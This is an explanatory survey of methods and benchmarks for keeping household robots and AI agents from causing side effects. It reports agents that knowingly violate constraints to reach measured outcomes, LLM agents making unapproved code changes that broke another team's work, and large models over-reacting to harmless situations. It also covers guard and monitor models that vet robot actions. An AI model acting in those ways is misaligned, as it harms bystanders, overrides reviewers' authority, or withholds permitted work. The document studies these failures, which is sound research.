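In the user study, 30 people taught a robot arm to deliver a soft toy and a box across a table without hitting fragile objects. Each person tried four methods. One method, from *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), chooses the type of question based on how reliably the person answers. Participants rated the workload from 1 to 7 and the robot's competence from 1 to 9.

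| Method | Average penalty | Workload | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive selection | 3.83 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Adaptive question types, random states | 11.55 | 2.26 | 5.88 |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Question types chosen by reliability | 5.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |

Choosing states well and varying the questions both made a large difference to the penalty. The advantage over the reliability method is much less certain, because the gap of 1.17 is smaller than the standard error of 1.21 for adaptive selection.

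The evidence of saved effort is also weak. Workload was only 0.30 points lower with adaptive selection than with the reliability method, a difference that was not statistically significant. Workload differed significantly only between the reliability method and asking about random states. People did find approving actions significantly easier than demonstrating them, with ratings of 2.11 and 2.62, so a robot could save them some effort by asking for demonstrations less often.

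### Changing the surroundings

People can also change the surroundings so that the robot does less harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping, and cite Amazon's warehouses as a precedent, where the company covered skylights to reduce glare for its robots. In their method, the robot shares examples of its planned routes, and a person, or a program acting for one, estimates the harm. The person then considers possible changes and picks the one with the highest utility:

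utility = reduction in side effect penalty − cost of the change

The robot replans in the changed surroundings. If it can no longer complete its task within its slack, the person drops the change and tries another.

Suppose crushing the seedlings has a penalty of 10. A fence costs 3 and a raised walkway over the bed costs 5, so their utilities are 7 and 5, and the person tries the fence first. But the fence forces the robot onto the path, which lowers its return from 6 to 4. If the robot's slack is 1, this drop of 2 rules out the fence, and the walkway is the better choice because it leaves the route unchanged.

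In the box-pushing world, the person could choose from 24 changes, including moving a vase, removing a rug or covering it with a protective sheet. The person needed to see at most five example routes to find a change that prevented the side effects without altering the robot's route. In a driving world with potholes, ten routes were enough if the person considered every possible change, such as filling the holes or lowering the speed limit. Considering only four changes reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

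Shaping the environment can eliminate harm that the robot could not otherwise avoid. A robot can't push a box across a fully carpeted room without touching the carpet, but a sheet laid over the carpet keeps it clean. The robot needs no information about side effects and doesn't have to learn from feedback, so this approach also suits ordinary vacuums and lawnmowers. Someone who knows where the robot goes can fence off a flower bed before the robot's first run.

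However, the person has to predict the robot's behavior and have both the skill and the right to make the change. A household can fence its own garden bed but may not be allowed to put a fence across a shared lawn. Permanent changes can also cause new side effects or interfere with other tasks and machines, and the method doesn't account for this. A fence that protects the seedlings from the robot might also keep hedgehogs out of the garden.

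### Harm that depends on a sequence of actions

The learned penalty applies to one action in one state, but some side effects depend on a sequence of actions. For example, grass might recover from two crossings in a week but die after a third. Suppose dead grass has a penalty of 9. A penalty of 3 per crossing gives the right total for three crossings, but it also penalizes a robot that crosses once and does no harm. Applying the full 9 at the third crossing requires the robot to track how many times it has already crossed.

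Saisubramanian and colleagues define side effects broadly enough to include those whose probability depends on everything the agent has done. But their feedback method can handle these only if the penalty can be split into separate amounts for each action. A designer could add the number of crossings to the state, though only after someone recognizes that the number matters. The same applies to the wet floor in the smart home, where opening the window does no harm until the sprinkler runs.

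Environment shaping can handle these cases because the person judges the robot's whole route. Stepping stones across the lawn would protect the grass without anyone working out how many crossings it can survive.

### Poor feedback and missing information

*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* assumes that any feedback people give is immediate and accurate. But a garden's owner might find crushed seedlings on Saturday, after the robot has been out every day since Monday. If the owner rejects what the robot is doing at that moment, the robot learns to avoid that action instead of the one that crushed the seedlings.

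People also make mistakes, which affect some types of feedback more than others. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that demonstrations are the most informative type of feedback when a person chooses very reliably. As people become less reliable, comparisons between two options become more informative than demonstrations, because the robot can leave out uninformative options.

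Even accurate feedback can mislead the agent. Saisubramanian and colleagues' method treats every action other than the person's correction as harmful. If the owner stops the robot at the edge of the bed and steers it left, the robot also learns that turning right is harmful, even if the path goes both ways. The method also treats any action that the person doesn't interrupt as acceptable. If the owner silently watches the robot tip bottles into the bin at six in the morning, the robot learns that doing so is acceptable.

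A neighbor woken by a garden robot has no part in the robot's training. An agent that considers other people's returns could account for the neighbor, but only if its distribution of value functions already includes one for someone who sleeps until seven. The agent also can't infer the neighbor's preferences from a tidy garden, because disturbed sleep leaves no trace there. Someone has to speak for the people who can't give feedback, and that person again has to think of every possible harm in advance.

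Feedback also helps little if the agent can't sense what distinguishes a harmful action from a harmless one. Saisubramanian and colleagues repeated their tests with agents that did not represent the floor surface or the puddles, and these agents avoided side effects less well. Suppose rugs cover a fifth of a floor, and pushing a box over one has a penalty of 10. A robot that can't detect rugs would learn an average penalty of 2 for every push, so it would have no reason to steer around the rugs.

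With all of the feedback methods here except demonstrations and comparisons, an agent may learn about a harm by causing it. People may accept one dirty rug if the robot avoids rugs afterwards, but nobody would accept a child's injury as a way for it to learn. Methods with a slack are also unsuitable for such serious harms because they put the task first. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that a robot could explore in a simulator when the real world is too risky, but the simulator's designer would still have to specify the penalties.

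## Whether household agents built on large models notice side effects

The feedback methods assume that an agent starts with no information about side effects. A robot controlled by a large language model starts with some, because the model's training text often mentions wet floors, hot stoves and trampled flower beds. If the model used this information reliably, nobody would have to list the seedlings or stop the robot at the edge of the flower bed.

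An RL agent trained on one task compares actions by the reward they bring. A planner built on a language model receives an instruction in words, such as "take out the recycling", and chooses a suitable next action from a list of skills. HomeLoop tested vision-language models (VLMs) as planners. Vision-language-action (VLA) models instead output the robot's movements directly. These models need no reward while they run, although developers often use RL at some stage of training. The indifference argument therefore applies to them less directly, and a language model may spare the seedlings even if the instruction doesn't mention them.

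To spare the seedlings, the robot has to recognize that its wheels would crush them, choose the longer path, and stay on it. A failure at any of these steps leaves the same crushed bed, but the remedies differ. For example, better cameras won't help a robot that sees the seedlings and drives over them anyway.

### Checking safety during the task

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models (VLMs) as household planners in 161 simulated scenarios with 388 safety risks in total. At each step, the model receives images of the scene, a list of objects and a record of its earlier actions, then picks one of 18 skills, such as opening, wiping or placing something. Some risks appear only as the model works. For example, a model told to put an apple on a plate may have to open a cabinet before it can see that the plate is dirty.

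In IS-Bench, each risk has a safety condition and an action that triggers the condition. About a quarter of the conditions must be met before the action. For example, a plate must be clean before the robot puts an apple on it. The rest must be met afterwards, such as turning off the stove after cooking. If the benchmark checked only the final state, a robot could put the apple on a dirty plate, then wipe the plate, and still pass. A run therefore counts as safe only if the model completes the task and meets every condition that its actions triggered.

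When given a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3 percent of its tasks, but only 33.8 percent without violating a safety condition. It met 81.5 percent of the conditions that apply after an action but only 16.7 percent of those that apply before one. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can often work out the later conditions from its record of actions, such as turning on the stove, but has to look at the scene to notice a bottle of oil beside the burner.

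The conditions cover only some kinds of side effect. They come from 30 principles that GPT-4o proposed and the researchers filtered. GPT-4o was told to focus on harm to people, and the principles deal with hazards such as fires, electric shocks, falls, spills and spoiled food. None protects plants or a neighbor's sleep, so a robot could meet every condition and still crush the seedlings. The simulation also has no people moving around.

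### Is recognition the bottleneck?

Lu and colleagues ran the models with three kinds of prompt: one with the general reminder, one with an instruction to identify the risks first and then plan around them, and one with the exact safety conditions.

| Model | General reminder: completed / safely | Safety reasoning: completed / safely | Conditions stated: completed / safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% / 33.8% | 53.8% / 33.8% | 76.3% / 67.5% |
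| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% / 42.5% | 75.0% / 52.5% | 66.3% / 58.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% / 38.8% | 56.3% / 33.8% | 83.8% / 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5% / 27.3% | 49.1% / 29.8% | 57.1% / 45.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.5% / 22.5% | 22.5% / 13.8% | 30.0% / 15.0% |

Safety reasoning raised the share of GPT-4o's completed tasks that were safe from 42 to 63 percent, but GPT-4o completed so many fewer tasks that the share of all tasks it completed safely did not change. Stating the conditions doubled that share, from 33.8 to 67.5 percent, with only a small loss in completed tasks. The percentages for GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude are all multiples of 1.25, which fits a run of 80 scenarios but not one of 161, so small differences in the table mean little.

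Lu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is noticing risks, since the better models could handle most of the risks that were described to them. This is plausible, but stating a condition indicates that something matters as well as that it exists. A model that had detected the dirty plate but gave it little weight would also do better after being instructed to clean it. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate recognizing a side effect from choosing to avoid it.

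In another, more direct test of recognition, they marked the positions of visible objects in the images without indicating which ones were dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro then identified 65.7 percent of the risks before planning, compared with 47.8 percent without the marks. The models had apparently missed some risks because they did not locate objects accurately.

GPT-4o mini had trouble with the last step, which was avoiding the harm. When told the conditions, it met 71 percent of those it triggered, up from 44 percent with the general reminder. However, it completed only 30 percent of its tasks, about half as many as before.

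Agents can also recognize a problem and go ahead anyway. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 safety benchmarks and describes one in which agents recognized that they were violating a constraint but continued to achieve the outcome they were measured on. That benchmark does not concern household robots, but a robot told to deliver as fast as possible might likewise cross a seedbed even though it recognizes that it shouldn't.

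### Newer models and needless caution

Models newer than GPT-4o still complete some tasks unsafely. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 planned the actions of a simulated robot and completed 65.8 percent of the tasks, but only 24.8 percent without triggering a safety risk.

*EmbodiSafety* (2026) includes some of the most recent models. It reports separate rates for harm, under-reaction and over-reaction, both for single snapshots and for longer sequences called trajectories.

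| Model | Harm: snapshots / trajectories | Under-reaction: snapshots / trajectories | Over-reaction: snapshots / trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.6 / 3.4 | 49.2 / 42.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.4 / 1.3 | 6.5 / 7.0 | 41.7 / 26.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 / 2.5 | 5.2 / 10.2 | 47.0 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.0 / 13.9 | 64.7 / 23.2 | 1.9 / 47.4 |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 24.8 / 83.5 | 51.1 / 88.3 | 26.1 / 1.8 |

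The three large models had low rates of harm and much higher rates of over-reaction. This agrees with HomeLoop, where GPT-6 Astra also over-reacted to harmless alarms. The two small models show that this pattern can easily reverse. Qwen3.5-4B mostly under-reacted to snapshots but over-reacted to trajectories.

A robot that treats every situation as dangerous also judges side effects poorly. It might refuse to cross a lawn because it could crush ants, or close the water main whenever someone spills a glass of water.

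Results from one benchmark may not predict those from another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings do not agree at all and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.10, which is no evidence of agreement. The four benchmarks covered harmful requests, instructions hidden in data, and misaligned goals. Household benchmarks might agree more closely, but a high score on one would not be enough to show that a robot is safe in general.

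### Checking an action before it happens

If the planner misses side effects, a second model can check its actions. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) built a guard that receives an image and a proposed action before the robot acts. It reports whether the action is risky, what type of risk it involves and which objects cause it. The guard has to assess the action and the scene together. For example, when a power strip lies below a potted plant, moving the strip is safe, but watering the plant could soak it.

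The researchers trained two small versions on about 15,100 pairs of synthetic images and actions. They then tested these and other models on 329 real photographs from homes and laboratories, each paired with an action. Some scenes had a hazard that the action would trigger, some had a hazard that the action would avoid, and some had no hazard.

No model did well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 58.4 percent, but guessing would score about 50 percent because the test had roughly equal numbers of harmless and risky cases. It misclassified 83.3 percent of the harmless cases as risky. On a smaller sample, people were right 85.6 percent of the time and GPT-5.1 only 55.5 percent, so the photographs contained enough information for much higher accuracy.

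Choi and colleagues describe their guard as competitive with much larger models. Its larger version scored 54.3 percent on the full set of photographs, close to GPT-5.1's 55.8 percent, but both scores were only slightly better than guessing. When this version correctly flagged a risk, it identified the cause in 14.6 percent of cases, compared with 33.4 percent for GPT-5.1.

Identifying the cause affects what the robot does next. Choi and colleagues gave models reports from several guards, had the models choose a response, and compared their choices with plans written by people.

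| Report from the guard | Choices that matched the human plan |
|---|---|
| Type of risk and cause both right | 90.4% |
| Only the type wrong | 78.5% |
| Only the cause wrong | 58.6% |
| Both wrong | 28.4% |

For instance, if a guard reports a pan handle sticking out over the edge of a counter as a fire risk, the robot may respond to the supposed fire risk and leave the handle where it is. The results support the view that recognition is the main difficulty, although the situations that the guards misidentified may also have been harder to respond to.

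The guard can assess only what the camera shows, so it would miss a lit stove outside the picture. It also needs a written description of each action, which a vision-language-action (VLA) model that directly controls a robot's motors doesn't provide. Choi and colleagues did not test the guard on physical robots.

### Raising an alarm in time

Some dangers become visible only once the robot is moving. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could detect unsafe robot actions in 438 videos, some from a physics simulator and others from a video generator. The videos are set in five kinds of room and on balconies, which are the only outdoor setting.

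For each video, people marked the moment when the robot first visibly moves toward the danger and the moment after which nobody can prevent the harm. The best time for an alarm is from the first moment to 200 milliseconds before the second.

| Model | Videos flagged as dangerous | Alarm before any visible move toward danger | Alarm at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.1% | 37.9% | 13.9% |
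| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.6% | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97.0% | 53.9% | 22.2% |
| HD-Guard | 86.5% | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The high rates in the second column are less impressive than they look, because every video contains a hazard and a model that always raised an alarm would score 100 percent. An alarm that comes before the robot has moved toward the danger probably isn't a response to that danger. GPT-5.1 flagged three quarters of the videos but raised the alarm at the best time in only about one in seven.

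HD-Guard, Pu and colleagues' own system, uses a small, fast model that watches continuously, stops the robot when the danger is obvious, and passes unclear cases to a larger, slower model. It raised early alarms less often than the other three systems in the table, but it takes 3.1 seconds on average to respond, and Pu and colleagues note that these hazards typically unfold within one second. They argue that its tendency to react early makes up for the delay, but this is true only if something in the video justified the early alarm.

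A monitor of this kind can also prevent only harm that is visible beforehand. It could stop a robot about to drive into the seedlings, but a video of bottles going into a bin would not show that the neighbor is asleep.

### A cap on expected harm

Guards leave the robot's own policy unchanged. Constrained RL instead trains the agent to keep harm below a limit. Besides the reward, the agent receives a cost cₜ at each step, and the training looks for a policy that solves this problem:

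maximize E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], subject to E[ c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … ] ≤ d

The first sum is the usual expected return. The second is the expected cost, and d is the most that the designer will accept.

Suppose the recycling robot has a cost of 1 for crushing the seedlings, again without discounting. If the cap d is 0, it must take the path, which returns 4. A fixed penalty of 3 also makes it take the path, because crossing the bed then returns 6 − 3 = 3. But if a parked wheelbarrow lengthens the path from 6 steps to 8, the path returns only 2. The robot with the fixed penalty then crosses the bed, while the robot with the cap still takes the path.

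A common way to enforce the cap is to adjust the penalty weight λ during training:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η(C − d) )

Here C is the current policy's expected cost and η is the step size. With λ = 1 and η = 0.6, the robot at first crosses the bed, for a return of 5 after the penalty. Its cost of 1 is over the cap of d = 0, so λ rises to 1.6 and then to 2.2. Crossing the bed then returns 3.8, less than the 4 for the path, so the robot takes the path. The designer does not have to guess the right λ, but still has to choose d and define the cost.

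The cap applies to an average, so with d = 0.5 the robot could cross the bed at random on half of its trips, for an average return of 5. A designer might accept a cap of 0.01 for scratched walls, which allows an average of one scratch per hundred trips, but not the same cap for injured children. A slack does the reverse and caps the loss of task reward.

Zhang and colleagues applied RL with constraints to a VLA model in a 2025 method called SafeVLA. Its household test, Safety-CHORES, uses a simulated robot with an arm in randomly generated indoor scenes. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), which uses the same test, the robot sees through two cameras, receives a written instruction, and chooses among 20 actions for moving around and handling objects. The test defines five kinds of hazard in advance:

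- corners
- blind spots
- fragile collections
- critical points
- dangerous equipment

This list would obviously include a shelf of glasses, but it might omit a muddy track across a carpet or a noise that wakes the neighbor. If it does, training with these costs would give the robot no reason to avoid either. The VLA model may have learned in earlier training that people dislike mud on carpets, but the constraint doesn't require it to act on that knowledge. *SafeDojo* (2026) notes that constrained methods for general control usually rely on costs defined in advance. It proposes predicting future costs with a model that generates video of the results of the robot's actions. This could help a robot anticipate a falling glass, but the method still needs a definition of what counts as a cost.

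*VLSA* (2025) objects that methods like SafeVLA need expensive retraining and treat safety as a soft objective instead of a hard limit. A cap on expected cost is stricter than a fixed penalty, but the average can stay below the cap while single trips go badly, so the objection has some force. VLSA adds a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot works, without further training. Like the rule against running the sprinkler while a window is open, these constraints cover only what someone has written into them.

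### A penalty stated in words

Designers can also tell a language model about a penalty without training it on one. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested this with two agents working on a company's shared code rather than in a home. Each agent had its own task. Sometimes one needed a change that only the other could make, and the reviewer who should have approved it was unavailable. The other agent often made the change anyway, even though neither was rewarded for helping.

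Some favors damaged the work of a third team uninvolved in the exchange. For example, an agent might raise a limit for every user of the system instead of adding a separate limit for the one that needed it. A harmless alternative always existed, but the tests available to the agents did not reveal the damage.

In the penalty condition, the researchers told the agents in their instructions that they would earn 10 points for each test they passed on their own tasks and lose 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed. The agents also saw a running record of their losses. The researchers did not change the model's training, so the penalty affected its behavior only through the text it read. In two other conditions, the agents lost no points but received a report after each task on what had failed. In one of these conditions, the report also included the exact change that caused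 the failure.

| Condition | Tasks with a favor | Favors that did harm | Harmless favors per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 77.5% | 43.9% | 43 |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 54 |
| Report of failures | 82.5% | 25.5% | 61 |
| Report with the exact cause | 87.0% | 20.7% | 69 |

The penalty nearly halved the share of favors that did harm, but agents also did fewer favors. Choudhury and colleagues found that agents sometimes avoided harm by choosing a safer change and sometimes by not helping at all. In one case, the favor that was dropped had been harmless. Harmless favors still became more common, because the number of harmful favors fell by more than the total number of favors.

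The reports reduced harm about as much as the penalty did, without reducing help. Agents in the penalty condition were also told when they had done damage, so this information may explain much of the penalty's effect. That would fit the IS-Bench results, where models did much better once they were told what to avoid. But each condition had only 200 tasks, and all used one model, GPT-6 Luna.

The same sentence about lost points would be easy to add to a household robot's instructions. The reports would be harder to reproduce, because they relied on automatic tests of the absent teams' software after every task, and a home has no such test for effects on the neighbor, the hedgehogs or the seedlings.
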